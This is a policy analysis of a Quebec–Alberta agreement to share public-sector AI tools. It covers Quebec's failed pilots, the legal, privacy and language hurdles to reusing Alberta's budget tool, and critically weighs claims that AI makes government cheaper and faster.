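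Each public body has to set up its own governance structure, which may be hard for a small college. Templates like the ones Alberta wrote for its AI agents could help with the more technical parts of the measures, such as tests and access limits, but a hospital would still have to decide for itself who should accept a privacy risk.

Alberta could learn all of this by reading a good translation. It would learn more from the people who have applied the measures, such as how long a privacy assessment takes and which requirements public bodies tend to skip. Quebec has had a binding version in full effect only since June 2026, so it may not have many answers yet.

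### Three pilots that stalled

The day after he signed the inventory order, Caire announced three experiments at a press conference. One was a chatbot for Données Québec, the government's open-data site. The other two would automate paperwork. One would check the billing data of firms that sell professional services to the government, and the other would enroll new civil servants in their group insurance. In a Quebec government release about its AI initiatives, Caire said they would encourage ministries to share good practices.

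The results took much longer to come out. On November 22, 2024, officials summarized the experiments in an internal note to the ministry's deputy minister. The note became public on July 10, 2026, four days before Quebec signed the agreement with Alberta, when the ministry answered an access-to-information request for every document on the conclusions and results of the three pilots. The MCN's *Demande d'accès aux documents* (2026) contains only this note, with some passages blacked out.

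For the two paperwork projects, the team used Microsoft's Power Automate, which lets people assemble simple workflows with little programming. It mapped the processes in autumn 2023, built prototypes the following spring and tried them in government offices over the summer. The note lists what went wrong:

- The team had trouble getting access to data, and the employees who knew the processes had little time to help.
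- At least one process was too inefficient to be worth automating as it stood.
- Security restrictions disabled some of the tool's features, and the ministry lacked the expertise to find alternatives.
- Nobody could offer the offices technical support if the automation failed, which made full deployment too risky.

The software also needed an expensive feature, optical character recognition, to turn the page images in the PDFs into text. The alternatives required either GPUs, the specialised processors that run most AI models, or commercial products that the government had already approved, and the ministry could get neither. Its rules for tools like Power Automate were also unfinished. According to the note's conclusion, the MCN was not mature enough to deploy automated workflows in its administration.

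The experiment with the chatbot, which was meant to answer questions in French about the site's 1,400 datasets, ran from March to August 2024. Early that autumn, the ministry decided not to put it into production. The conversations did not flow well, and the chatbot was slow and struggled with complex questions and errors. Here too the ministry had trouble getting the technology it wanted. Its cloud broker had not approved any ready-made AI product that would have sped up the design, and suppliers' restrictive terms of use kept the team from using private language models and the GPUs it needed.

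Some of these reasons are weaker now. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, and a chatbot that answers questions about 1,400 datasets would be a modest project today. The note's criticism that the tools on the market were immature is therefore of little use in judging what Quebec could build now.

Better models do not help an office whose staff have no time to explain their work, or a process that makes no sense. On Alberta's PRISM project, employees recorded their work in the old software and attended progress meetings. The Quebec team did not get this cooperation from the offices it was trying to help. Learning how Alberta got that much of its employees' time may be more useful to Quebec than the code.

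The note is also useful to Alberta, because governments seldom write down so plainly why a project failed. It would be more useful if it included the hours saved by the two paperwork prototypes. The ministry had users evaluate them in summer 2024 and assessed the benefits, but the released text gives no figure.

### The chatbot for Quebec.ca

After the Données Québec experiment, the ministry planned to use open-source software to build a base for conversational agents that different public bodies could share. Its June 2024 survey of public bodies had found a lot of enthusiasm for these agents, with 37 chatbots or virtual assistants already in development. A first version of the shared base would go on Quebec.ca, the government's main website.

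The schedule in the note was slow. The ministry would spend all of 2025 writing the business case, finish a minimal working product by June 2026, launch the chatbot in December 2026 and make the base available to other public bodies in 2027. Quebec.ca already had a simpler virtual agent during the pandemic, which answered questions about COVID-19.

The December launch will not happen. In July 2026, The Canadian Press reported in a story carried by L'Écho de Laval that Quebec had abandoned AI and automation initiatives in the civil service, including the Quebec.ca chatbot, after the pilots.

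Kelly told The Canadian Press in August that Quebec's public bodies were still trying out conversational agents internally, Le Journal de Joliette reported. A call centre employee, for instance, can ask one for an answer while a citizen is on the line, which should shorten the call. Kelly gave no date for letting the public use such tools directly, and said each ministry or public body would decide when its own tools were ready.

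Starting with employees is a reasonable choice, since they can catch a wrong answer before it reaches the public. But if every public body now builds its own assistant, Quebec loses the main advantage of the shared base. The base would also have been a good candidate for sharing under the agreement, because the ministry planned to build it from open-source software for many users.

### The vulnerability finder and the Copilot courses

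Duranceau suggested sharing a tool that finds vulnerabilities, but almost nothing about it appears to be public, not even its name, who built it or which systems it has checked. The inventory excludes cybersecurity projects, so it doesn't provide these details either.

Alberta's AI agents already scan source code and probe running applications, so to be useful to Alberta, Quebec's tool would have to be cheaper or catch flaws that Alberta's agents miss. The provinces could test this by running both on one old application and comparing the results. They would not need to exchange lists of weaknesses in their live systems, which neither government would want to circulate.

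The Copilot training that Duranceau mentioned fits the December 2025 measures, which require a public body to offer a course before it deploys a generative AI system. The course must include any training the MCN provides on the subject. Alberta has much the same policy.

Much of Quebec's Copilot training is probably recent, because the suspension stopped new licences and deployments until December 2025. Quebec does not seem to have published how many employees have taken the training or what it covers. Alberta has the larger public programme, but its academy has users from across Canada and needs French material for the francophones among them. Quebec's trainers have presumably written some that Alberta could use.

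### A test bench at Université Laval

On August 21, 2026, five weeks after the agreement with Alberta, the MCN and Université Laval in Quebec City announced a "test bench" for AI in public services. Université Laval (2026) describes it as a secure space where public servants and researchers can try out specific uses of AI. The government is providing $2.1 million over two years and may add $1 million for a third. The university's Institut intelligence et données, which specialises in AI and data science, will help design the experiments and pass on the lessons to the government.

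The project is one of several that the ministry started in its last months. In June it had agreed to hold workshops with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec partners with Canadian artificial intelligence company Cohere* (2026).

The test bench could provide some of what the 2024 pilots lacked. The partners have promised suitable computing capacity and clear governance, and the institute's researchers have the expertise the ministry's team was missing. It is less clear who in the offices that are supposed to use the results will have the time. About $1 million a year is a small budget for a government in which 156 public bodies have declared AI projects, so the researchers will have to choose projects carefully.

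The university's announcement does not connect the test bench to Alberta, but it would be a good place to try an Alberta tool, because the agreement provides no money for testing and the researchers would have no stake in the tool's success. If the two years of initial funding began with the announcement, they will end in August 2028, almost three years before the agreement with Alberta expires.

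## What would it take to use one province's AI tool in the other?

Suppose a Quebec ministry decides to adopt Alberta's budget-authorisation tool, the one Duranceau suggested sharing. Neither government has announced such a plan. The tool's workings are not public, so suppose also that it checks each spending request against the budget and recommends an answer to the official who decides. Most requests would be for things like laptops and office leases. Privacy law would apply to the few that involve individuals, such as an employee's travel claim or a resident's grant application.

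### The right to use and change the code

Quebec would need permission to copy Alberta's budget tool, change it and let contractors work on it. The MIT licence on Alberta's Velocity code allows all of this, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. But the budget tool does not appear to be part of that release, and the Alberta government's summary of the agreement does not mention licences. Alberta could put the tool under the MIT licence too, or the provinces could write their own terms.

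The MIT licence would suit Quebec better than a private permission, which might lapse if either province ended the agreement. A private permission might also cover only the ministry that asked for it, so a hospital that wanted the tool a year later would have to ask for its own.

A licence from Alberta can't cover services that Alberta itself rents, so if the tool sends requests to a commercial AI model, Quebec needs its own contract with the supplier. The ministry should check early that it can get one, because trouble obtaining AI products helped to stall Quebec's open-data chatbot.

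### Connecting the tool to Quebec's accounts

The tool would also have to read a different financial system. For example, a ministry might request $40,000 of laptops from a budget line with $50,000 left, when it has already reserved $15,000 of that for a contract it has not yet paid. Only $35,000 is available, so the tool should not recommend approval. The same code could handle this correctly in Alberta, but if Quebec's system keeps reserved amounts in a field that the tool does not read, the tool will find $50,000 and recommend approval.

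To use Alberta's tool, Quebec's programmers would have to write an adapter to convert Quebec's records into the format the tool reads. They would also have to replace Alberta's rules on who can approve what amount. That would be quick if Alberta keeps those rules in a settings file, but slow if its developers scattered them through the code. The calculations may also differ, because Quebec has a provincial sales tax and Alberta doesn't.

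Common data formats would reduce this work. Dudoit, Labillois and Hubert (2026) argue in *Interopérabilité des données du secteur public au Canada* that Canadian governments are ready to coordinate on making data work across their systems, and that the 2025 cybersecurity agreement was only a first step. For one budget tool, though, writing an adapter would be much faster than getting two treasuries to agree on a format.

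### Privacy and security review

Section 63.5 of Quebec's access and privacy act requires a privacy impact assessment for any project to acquire, develop or overhaul an information system that involves personal information (Éditeur officiel du Québec, *Accès aux documents des organismes publics*, 2024, consolidated to November 30). The ministry must consult its access and privacy committee from the start of the project. The committee can suggest protections at any stage, such as naming someone to carry them out or writing them into a supplier's contract.

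The assessment must be proportionate to how sensitive the information is, how much of it there is and what the ministry will do with it. A tool that reads mostly laptop requests should need a fairly short one. If it also reads grant applications with details of people's health or income, the assessment will take longer.

Much depends on where the tool runs. If Quebec installs the code and the AI model on its own servers in the province, the files stay there. If the tool sends them to a model elsewhere, section 70.1 of the act applies. Before personal information leaves Quebec, the ministry must assess:

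- how sensitive the information is;
- what the recipient will use it for;
- what protections it would have, including those in a contract;
- what law applies at the destination.

The information can leave only if the assessment shows it would be adequately protected, and only under a written agreement that takes account of the results. The same conditions apply when the ministry hires an outside company to store or use the information on its behalf. The few exceptions don't cover other provinces in general, so storing the information on a server in Calgary requires an assessment, just as storing it in Virginia does.

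Alberta's law complicates the last item on the list. Section 3 of the *Protection of Privacy Act* (Alberta King's Printer, 2024, current to June 11, 2025) excludes information "collected, used or disclosed by" the government of another province. This probably just keeps Alberta from regulating what other governments do, but a literal reading could also exclude files that a Quebec ministry had collected and then sent to Alberta. A written agreement could impose equivalent protections, but bringing the code to Quebec and leaving the files there would be simpler.

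Quebec's security staff would then have to examine the program in its new setting. They could start from Alberta's test results but not rely on them entirely, because the adapter, the user accounts and perhaps the model would be new. Before handing over the code, Alberta should remove passwords, internal network addresses and any real records that developers left in as examples.

### Putting the tool into French

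A June 2022 reform of the Charter of the French Language, Quebec's main language law, requires the province's ministries and other government bodies to use French in an exemplary way. *Politique linguistique de l'État* (Roberge, 2023), a memo to the cabinet from the minister then responsible for the French language, cites section 13.1 of the Charter for this duty. The Charter also has a chapter on the language of the Administration, which is included in *Charte de la langue française annotée*, an annotated text by the law firm Fasken.

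The Charter also provides for a state language policy, which the Gouvernement du Québec says must cover the language the state uses in information technology. The current version is the Ministère de la Langue française's *Politique linguistique de l'État* (2025). A separate policy from December 2006 covers French in information technology. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique lists it among the foundations of its own language rules.

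According to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Technologies de l'information*, a guide for public bodies, the software, databases and systems that staff use must be in French so that staff can work entirely in that language. For the budget tool, this would include menus, error messages, help pages and database category names, and presumably the recommendations the AI writes. It is less clear whether programmers' comments in the code would also have to be in French. Public bodies must adopt a directive stating when they intend to use another language where the Charter allows it, and the ministry could address the comments there.

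Current AI models write good French, so translation should take little work, but public finance terms need more care. In a Quebec budget document, *crédits* are usually sums that the legislature has authorised a ministry to spend, and an *engagement* is money the ministry has committed. A tool whose instructions assume English terms could misinterpret either word, so someone who knows Quebec's budget rules should check the French version.

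### Testing on Quebec's own files

The ministry could start by running the tool on old requests and comparing its recommendations with what officials decided. It should count the bad requests that the tool lets through separately from the good ones that it blocks, because the overall rate of agreement would not be very informative. If officials rightly refused 20 out of 1,000 requests, for example, a tool that recommended approving everything would agree with them 98 per cent of the time but catch none of the bad requests.

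If the old files contain personal information, the ministry needs a legal ground for using them in a test. Section 65.1 of the Quebec act normally limits a public body to the purpose for which it collected the information. One exception is for compatible purposes, which must have a "relevant and direct" link to the original purpose. Testing a budget tool on old budget requests probably qualifies. The ministry would have to record this use in a register that anyone can ask to see.

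If the test bench at Université Laval did the testing, its researchers would need access to the files. To give identifiable files to people doing research, the ministry must first conclude, in a privacy assessment, that:

- the research needs information that identifies people;
- asking for everyone's consent would be unreasonable;
- the public interest in the research outweighs the effect on privacy;
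- the researchers will keep the information confidential;
- they will receive only what they need.

The ministry must then sign an agreement with the researchers and send it to the Commission d'accès à l'information, Quebec's privacy regulator. The agreement takes effect 30 days after the commission receives it. The ministry could avoid most of this by giving the researchers invented files, or requests that involve no individuals.

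Alberta's developers might also want to see a file that makes the tool fail. Quebec could allow this under section 67.2 of its act, which covers people who carry out a task for a public body. The ministry would need a written mandate, the assessment for sending the file outside Quebec and, normally, confidentiality undertakings from those who see it. Making up a request that causes the same failure would usually be easier.

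Alberta could help by sending synthetic test data, which is artificial data with the structure and patterns of real records but no link to anyone in them. Under Alberta's law, a public body can give such data to another Alberta public body for any purpose. Quebec's ministry is presumably not a "public body" under that law, so it would have to sign an agreement not to try to identify anyone and to destroy the data after use. Quebec could use the data to check that the tool works as Alberta's developers intended, but it would have to test the tool on its own requests to find out whether it works in Quebec.

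### Looking after it later

Once the tool was in use, Quebec and Alberta would have separate copies. Each time Alberta fixed a fault, Quebec's programmers would have to check whether their copy had the same fault and whether the fix would break the adapter. If they put this off for two years, the copies might differ so much that Alberta's fixes no longer worked in Quebec's.

The provinces could reduce the problem by keeping a common core and putting Quebec's adapter, French text and approval limits in separate files. Alberta would then have to accept some changes that only Quebec needed, and it has made no known promise to maintain anything it shares.

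The AI model will change too. Suppliers withdraw old versions, and a new one may give a different answer to the same request. Quebec should rerun its tests whenever the model changes, and a major rebuild of the system would require another privacy assessment under section 63.5. The ministry should name the people responsible for this work before it adopts the tool.

### What travels easily

Most of the difficulty in this example comes from the records, contracts and rules around the program. Courses, policies and other things that do not depend on these are much easier to move, though officials would have to check a borrowed policy against Quebec law. Code without data is also easy to move, at least for running on a developer's test machine.

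A supplier's licence to one government seldom lets another use the service. Settings tied to a single system have little value elsewhere, so the receiving province can't copy them, but it can learn from them how to write its own.

Models trained on citizens' files are the hardest to transfer. Quebec, for example, has a tool that predicts which pupils will drop out. Even if Quebec sent Alberta the model without any pupils' files, the model could have memorised details from the files it was trained on, and Quebec would have to consider that risk in its privacy assessment. The model would also have learned patterns from Quebec's schools that might not hold in Alberta's. Quebec could instead share the training method, and Alberta could train a new model on its own pupils' records. Alberta would still need legal authority to use those records. The Government of Alberta's *Protection of Privacy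 Act Guide* describes the law as "authority-based", which means that a public body needs a ground in law for what it does with personal information.

### What protects the person in the file

Both provinces have rules on automated decisions, but they apply at different points. The table lists the main rules, taken from the texts published by the Éditeur officiel du Québec and the Alberta King's Printer.

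| | Quebec | Alberta |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that make a decision based exclusively on automated processing | "Automated systems" that generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions |
| Notice | By the time the person learns of the decision | When the public body collects the information from the person |
| Explanation | On request: the information used, the reasons, and the main factors and parameters | No specific right in the privacy act |
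| Human review | A chance to put one's case to an employee who can revise the decision | No specific right in the privacy act |
| Correction | The person can have the information corrected | The public body must correct errors or attach a note, normally within 30 business days |

A resident whose grant application went through the budget tool might benefit little from the rights in the Quebec column. In the hypothetical case, the tool only recommends an answer and an official makes the decision. The decision is therefore not "exclusively" automated, so the special rights to notice, explanation and review do not apply. If the official approved every recommendation without reading the file, the resident could argue that the software had made the decision, but the act does not specify how much a person must do for a decision to count as human.

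Quebec's December 2025 measures partly fill this gap for tools that use generative AI, because they require explanations even when a system only affects a decision. The Gouvernement du Québec tells public bodies that their answers about fully automated decisions should let people understand the decision and the reasons for it. A ministry could easily give the same kind of answer about a tool's recommendation, even where the law does not require it.

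Alberta's rule on notice is wider because it includes recommendations. AFSC, a provincial corporation that lends to farmers and insures their crops, rewrote its privacy notice for clients after the rule took effect, according to its *Protecting your information*. But the required notice covers only what a public body intends when it collects the information, so someone who applied for a grant before the government thought of using AI might never receive notice of it.

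It is also unclear exactly what the Alberta rule covers. Mondaq's *Alberta proposes modernized public sector privacy and information access legislation*, a lawyers' commentary, noted that the bill did not define "automated system". The act doesn't either, although the cabinet can define terms by regulation. A spreadsheet formula that flags large expenses makes a kind of recommendation, so a cautious public body may well mention it in its notice.

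If something goes wrong, people should complain in the province whose government used their information, even if the other province wrote the software. When a Quebec public body refuses a person's written request, that person can ask for a review under section 135 of the access act. RACJ's *Loi sur l'accès aux documents des organismes publics*, a notice from the province's alcohol, racing and gaming regulator, explains this right to people whose requests the regulator refuses. Documents about the shared tool may be harder to get, because the act restricts access to information affecting intergovernmental relations. Lavery's *Act respecting Access to documents held by public bodies*, an unofficial English version of the act, lists this restriction.

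An Albertan who believes that a public body has misused their information must complain to that body first and give it 30 business days to respond. They can then go to the Information and Privacy Commissioner. An inquiry can take up to 180 business days, and the commissioner can double that limit, so the longest cases could last nearly a year and a half. The commissioner can order a public body to stop using the information or to destroy what it collected unlawfully. The law does not list compensation, or a new decision on a grant, among the possible orders.

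### What the commissioners want

Neither commissioner appears to have commented publicly on the agreement, and the Canadian Press report carried by CKOM quotes neither of them. But Alberta's commissioner has set an expectation that would affect tools the province might share. The OIPC's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA) Template and Completion Guide (POPA)* (2026), which the commissioner's office published on March 9, says public bodies' projects with automated systems also need an algorithm impact assessment, usually a set of questionnaires about harms such as bias, human rights violations and poor accessibility.

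The legal basis for requiring a separate assessment of the algorithm is fairly thin. The OIPC infers the requirement from a regulation that says the detail of a privacy assessment must match the complexity of the project. The inference is sensible, since an AI system can keep everyone's data secure and still treat some people unfairly. The office was developing its own tool for these algorithm assessments. If Alberta has completed such an assessment for the budget tool, Quebec should ask for it along with the code.

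In OIPC's *Letter to Minister Glubish regarding Bill 33, the Protection of Privacy Act* (2024), the commissioner's office quoted the ministry's view that the privacy act did not need a clause giving it priority over other laws, because "there should not ever be a conflict" with another act. One reason is that the privacy act lets a public body collect any information that another Alberta or federal law expressly authorises it to collect. The legislature could therefore let a tool use more personal information through another law, without amending the privacy act.

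Quebec's commission might not hear about the budget tool in advance. The commission must receive the agreement if the ministry gives identifiable files to researchers or sends information to another government for that government's own programmes. The provisions on privacy assessments and on information leaving Quebec do not themselves require the ministry to notify the commission. If the provinces shared only code, the commission might first learn of the tool from a complaint.

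### Who answers for an error

Suppose the tool wrongly recommends refusing a resident's grant and the official agrees. The Quebec ministry would have to answer to the resident, who should not have to find out who wrote the faulty code. The ministry made the decision, and Quebec's AI principles leave it responsible for its systems.

Quebec would have little chance of recovering its costs from Alberta. The MIT licence provides software "as is" and disclaims liability for faults, and the agreement's published terms do not mention liability. Alberta's privacy act also bars claims for damages over good-faith disclosure of personal information, but not over a wrong recommendation about a grant. Quebec could ask for different terms before taking the code, but Alberta would have little reason to accept financial risk for something it was giving away.

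Similarly, an Alberta public body that ran a Quebec tool would be responsible for how it used people's information. In a government department, the privacy act places many of these duties on the "head". Under the Government of Alberta's *Access to Information Act* (2024), the head is the minister in charge.

The province running the tool still needs to find the cause of the mistake, which might be Alberta's original code, Quebec's adapter, a mistranslated category or a new version of the AI model. To tell these apart, the ministry would have to keep a record of the request, the recommendation and the versions of the code and model in use that day. Alberta's act requires public bodies to keep personal information for at least a year after using it in a decision that directly affects someone, unless the person agrees to a shorter period. A Quebec ministry could keep its technical records for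 at least as long.

If the fault is in the original code, Albertans might be receiving wrong answers too. After a privacy breach that could cause serious harm, Quebec's act allows but does not require a public body to alert any organisation able to reduce the risk, which could include Alberta's government. However, a wrong recommendation is not necessarily a privacy breach. The steering committee could address this at almost no cost by having each province promise to report serious faults in shared code to the other within a few days.

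## Does AI make government work cheaper and faster?

When the two ministers signed the agreement, Glubish spoke of building applications "at up to 95 per cent less cost", and Duranceau said that AI would speed up the processing of files, requests and applications, according to the Government of Alberta. Alberta seems to have built a few systems very cheaply. But the 95 per cent figure compares the cost of building them with consultants' quotes and leaves out the cost of running them. There is much less evidence that citizens get answers sooner.

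### Where the 95 per cent comes from

Glubish did not name the applications at the signing, but the figure matches PRISM, the pair of property and construction systems at Alberta's Ministry of Infrastructure. Thirteen companies had bid to replace the property system. Glubish puts the upfront cost at $19 million and the total at about $54 million, including customisation, migration and four years of implementation, but not the construction system. The government cancelled the purchase and assigned both systems to an in-house team with a $5 million budget.

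After ten months, the team had spent $858,000 and was spending about $118,000 a month. Glubish estimated that both systems would cost $2.64 million in all, or 5 per cent of $54 million. At that rate of spending, the team had about 15 months of work left and would finish in the summer of 2027. The 95 per cent saving is therefore partly a forecast, but that isn't its main weakness, because the saving would still be 90 per cent if the final bill were twice the estimate.

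Hemmadi gives a different cost of $2.5 million over ten months, compared with a quote of $52 million over three years. This is also a saving of 95 per cent, but the $2.5 million may be the expected total, not the amount spent. All the figures appear to come from the Alberta government, and no outside audit of them seems to be public.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows what the consultants' system would have cost in the end. Glubish thinks more than $100 million, which would put the saving above 97 per cent. But he also explains that the bids were so high because the requirements were vague and the companies had to charge for the uncertainty. When Alberta builds a system itself, it takes on that risk. A fair total would include the cost of a few other Alberta projects that "didn't go anywhere", as Glubish acknowledged in an interview for *Seven years to an overnight success* (2026), an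 article by the consultancy Public Digital.

The comparison also mixes two changes, because Alberta replaced consultants with its own staff and gave those staff AI. For example, if the same team would have needed $10 million without AI, then AI would have cut the cost by 74 per cent, and the rest of the saving would have come from doing the work in-house. Quebec can copy Alberta's tools much faster than it can build up the same in-house skills. Glubish told Public Digital that PRISM "took seven years", counting the time Alberta spent developing those skills.

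The $2.64 million may also leave out some staff time. Glubish credits eight people from the technology ministry and 16 from Infrastructure. $118,000 a month is less than $15,000 for each of the eight, which might cover their pay and software but would leave little for the other 16. Glubish gives no figure for the cost of hosting, supporting and securing PRISM once the team has finished it.

### Alberta's other figures

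Alberta's officials have used the 95 per cent figure in several ways. Alford, the deputy minister, told Info-Tech that the ministry aims to cut both the cost and the time of providing IT services by as much as 95 per cent. In its July 6 announcement, carried by AWNA, the province said AI agents had shown the "potential" to cut the time needed to modernise critical systems by that much. The province also told Hemmadi that it could clear a $2 billion backlog of old systems in four years for 5 per cent of the normal cost. That would be $100 million for the whole backlog, including systems that are probably much harder to modernise than PRISM.

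Alford gave Info-Tech another example, an unnamed application quoted at $1.8 million to $1.9 million that the ministry built for about $100,000. This is again a saving of about 95 per cent compared with a quote. Alford expects the next application of the same kind to cost a fraction as much, because the team can reuse its templates.

These quotes are also likely to fall. In BetaKit's *Alberta’s AI push is rewriting the rules for government contractors*, Glubish warns companies not to bid at the prices of two years ago, because they now use AI too. If consultants offered the $54 million system for half the price, PRISM's saving would drop from 95 to 90 per cent, even though Alberta had spent the same amount.

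Alford says AI saves the ministry a total of $2 million a week, and that the ministry has returned $50 million to the Treasury Board. The returned money is better evidence of savings than a cancelled bid, because turning down a $54 million offer frees up $54 million only if the government had budgeted for the purchase. Alford did not break the $50 million down by project.

The savings are hard to see in the ministry's budget, which rose by $93 million to $1.1 billion for 2026–27, according to the transcript of a March hearing, the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Standing Committee on Alberta's Economic Future* (2026). The increase doesn't disprove the savings, since the ministry also pays for rural internet and research grants. But the budget includes $48.2 million for a programme to replace old systems and build new digital tools, and the price of a single application may not include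 its share of such spending. Glubish told the committee that the ministry was replacing some contractors with permanent employees trained in AI, so some of the savings may come from ending expensive contracts.

### What a cheaper build saves over a system's life

Suppose, for illustration, that a system costs $10 million over its lifetime, with $3 million spent on building it and $7 million on running it. Cutting the building cost by 95 per cent would save $2.85 million, or 28.5 per cent of the total. That is a large saving, but it is less than a third of the headline figure because the running costs stay the same.

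The overall saving also depends on how running costs change. If the new system is simpler and costs a fifth less to run, the saving rises to 42.5 per cent. If it needs paid AI models and more monitoring, and costs a fifth more to run, the saving falls to 14.5 per cent. An increase of about 41 per cent in running costs would eliminate the saving. Alberta hopes that merging old applications will lower maintenance costs, but Anthropic lists this as a goal, not a result.

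Lower building costs may also tempt ministries to build more systems. If a ministry builds two of these systems where it would once have built one, it pays $14.3 million instead of $10 million. Both systems may be worth having, but the ministry will not have saved money. Alford told Info-Tech that Alberta had about 1,400 systems and that the number was growing rapidly.

### What cheap building does to shared code

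If Alberta's figures are right, it is now cheap to do what Duranceau wants to avoid, "starting from scratch", so shared code is worth less than before.

Suppose an application that used to cost $5 million can now be rebuilt for $250,000. Reusing Alberta's code would then save Quebec at most $250,000, before the cost of adapting it. If adapting the code cost $150,000, Quebec would save $100,000, but if it cost $300,000, building its own application would be $50,000 cheaper.

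AI should make adaptation cheaper too, but the code still loses value. If adapting the $5 million application once cost $1 million and now costs $50,000, reuse still saves 80 per cent of the cost of a new build, but that saving has fallen from $4 million to $200,000. Negotiating a licence and holding a few months of meetings could use up a good part of that.

Tests, training and experience would become relatively more valuable. An agent can write a benefits program in days, but someone has to know the right answer for a parent who shares custody and changes jobs mid-month. A test that records the answer saves the next team from working it out again. Cioran likewise expects human judgment and well-managed data to be scarce.

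When an AI model keeps making the same mistake, an expert can write an instruction that prevents it and add it to a file that the model reads before starting work. Alford also suggested that software engineers and procurement specialists pool these files so that each group can work more safely in the other's field. Quebec and Alberta could do the same at almost no cost, though Quebec would have to remove anything that reflects only Alberta's rules.

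There are several ways this argument could fail:

- Quebec may not be able to build as cheaply as Alberta. Its own automation pilots never went into service. If a rebuild would cost Quebec $2 million, Alberta's code is worth up to $2 million to Quebec, whatever Alberta could build it for.
- Code in daily use has had corrections that no test records. PRISM's 643 users have been reporting faults to its developers, and a new program would start with faults of its own.
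- Small savings add up. At $200,000 each, 100 shared applications would save $20 million.
- Computing could stop getting cheaper. Cioran names this as the one development that would reverse his advice to governments, and it would make finished code more valuable again.

Maintenance is probably the best remaining reason to share code. In the $10 million example, AI brings the cost of building down to $150,000 but leaves $7 million in running costs. If maintaining a shared version cut those running costs by 5 per cent, each province would save $350,000, more than twice the cost of building the system. But the provinces would have to maintain the code together for years, which is a much bigger commitment than sending a copy.

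### What British departments found with Copilot

The evidence on ordinary AI assistants is broader and less dramatic. Three British evaluations tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, the kind of assistant that both provinces are giving their employees. Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports the results of the largest, which covered many parts of government. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot. Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) covers the third, at the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs benefits and pensions.

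| Trial | Participants | Dates | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across government | 20,000 employees | September 30 to December 31, 2024 | Staff reported saving 26 minutes a day |
| Business and Trade | 1,000 licences | October to December 2024 | Small time savings, no evidence of higher productivity |
| Work and Pensions | 3,549 employees | October 2024 to March 2025 | 19 minutes saved a day |

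The 26-minute saving reported in Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report* is the employees' own estimate. People are not very good at guessing how long a task would have taken without a tool, and those who like the tool may overestimate the time it saved.

In the UK Department for Business and Trade's trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, about 70 per cent of participants were volunteers and the department chose the rest at random. Only about 300 agreed to let the evaluators analyse their data, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. Copilot users made PowerPoint slides over seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reported that Copilot saved the most time on written work and made some other tasks slower.

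The results conflict less than they seem to, because an employee can finish a memo 20 minutes sooner without the department getting more done that week. The Business and Trade evaluation also had no comparison group and could easily have missed a small rise in output, so its failure to find a productivity gain is weak evidence that there was none.

In the Work and Pensions trial of Copilot, 73 per cent of participants said their work was better and 65 per cent felt more fulfilled. The trial focused on corporate staff in central offices, so it is a poor guide to how much Copilot would help people who handle benefit claims.

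All three trials, including the one Markson reported in February 2026, tested Copilot as it was in late 2024 and early 2025. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the British figures are probably low estimates of what an assistant can do now.

Alford told Info-Tech that Alberta and Quebec had each "proven" a productivity gain of 10 per cent from Copilot, and that every dollar spent on it returned $5 to $10 worth of staff time. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, 10 per cent is 45 minutes, far more than the saving in either British trial that gave a daily figure. Newer tools or a different way of measuring may explain the difference. Neither province seems to have published the evaluation behind the 10 per cent figure.

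### What agents have done with old systems

AI agents that rewrite whole systems are a different technology from the Copilot of 2024, and the British trials provide little evidence about them. Alberta is a major source of evidence on these agents. Its team has used Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models since 2025, and PRISM's developers also used Copilot and Google's Gemini. These tools are newer than the ones in the British trials, but the agents available at the end of 2026 are better.

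Anthropic reports other quick rebuilds besides that of the subsidy portal. But the company sells the models, and it says these results come from "some scenarios", so it is unclear how many systems took longer or how many the agents failed to rebuild.

Alberta's team estimates that a review like the 20-hour security scan could otherwise have taken 6.5 years, but the ministry might never have paid for one. The main benefit is therefore that the work got done at all. Its value depends on how serious the flaws were and how many the ministry fixed, which a figure in years or dollars doesn't measure.

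Alberta could easily settle many of the doubts about its method. It could pick 30 old applications at random, have agents try to rebuild all of them, and publish the full results, including the hours engineers spent on review and the applications the team gave up on. This would be much better evidence than two or three good systems.

### Whether citizens wait less

Duranceau promised faster processing. Alford told Info-Tech that people should not have to wait eight months for a review of their social services application when it could take eight minutes. The eight-minute review is a goal, and neither province appears to have published waiting times from before and after a service began using AI.

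Assistants like the 2024 Copilot would not save enough time to clear a large backlog quickly. For example, if an office receives and can process 1,000 applications a month and has a backlog of 8,000, a new applicant waits eight months. Saving each employee 26 minutes a day would raise the office's capacity by about 6 per cent, or 60 applications a month, if employees spent all the saved time on applications. The backlog would then take 11 years to clear. To clear it in one year, the office would have to process about two-thirds more applications than it does now.

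An AI agent that handled most routine applications could make government work cheaper and faster. However, it would also make or strongly influence decisions about people, so officials would need time to check its work. If an application is delayed by waiting for a doctor's letter or a document the applicant forgot, a faster agent will help only if it detects the problem on the first day.

### Measuring a joint pilot

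The OECD found that almost all of its member countries use AI in at least one area of government, but that few administrations systematically evaluate its financial and other effects. Quebec's Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique cites this finding in its July 2026 report on digital trends. The ministry calls the lack of evaluation a gap and says that AI projects will have to show their value. The published terms of the agreement it signed with Alberta that month set no targets.

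The provinces can use the method in the Secrétariat du Conseil du Trésor du Canada's *Feuille de route pour le déploiement à grande échelle des projets d’IA* (2026), a federal guide to extending AI projects from one organisation to others. It advises governments to measure the existing process before introducing the tool, set the results a pilot must reach before wider use, and then compare each organisation's performance with the starting point. It also recommends checking whether the long-term cost is sustainable.

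A joint pilot for a service that handles applications could measure:

- how long applicants wait from the day they apply to the day they get a decision;
- how many minutes employees spend on each application, including the time they spend checking and correcting the AI;
- how many decisions are wrong, with wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals counted separately;
- what each province spends on building, adapting, running and supporting the tool over at least three years.

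The tool should handle only some of the applications at first, chosen at random. Otherwise a quiet season or a few new employees could make it look better than it is. The sample also has to be large enough. If the error rate doubled from 2 to 4 per cent, a test with 1,000 applications in each group would typically find about 20 errors in one and 40 in the other, a difference that would seldom occur by chance. With 100 in each group, it would typically find about two errors in one and four in the other, and the provinces would learn almost nothing from the difference.

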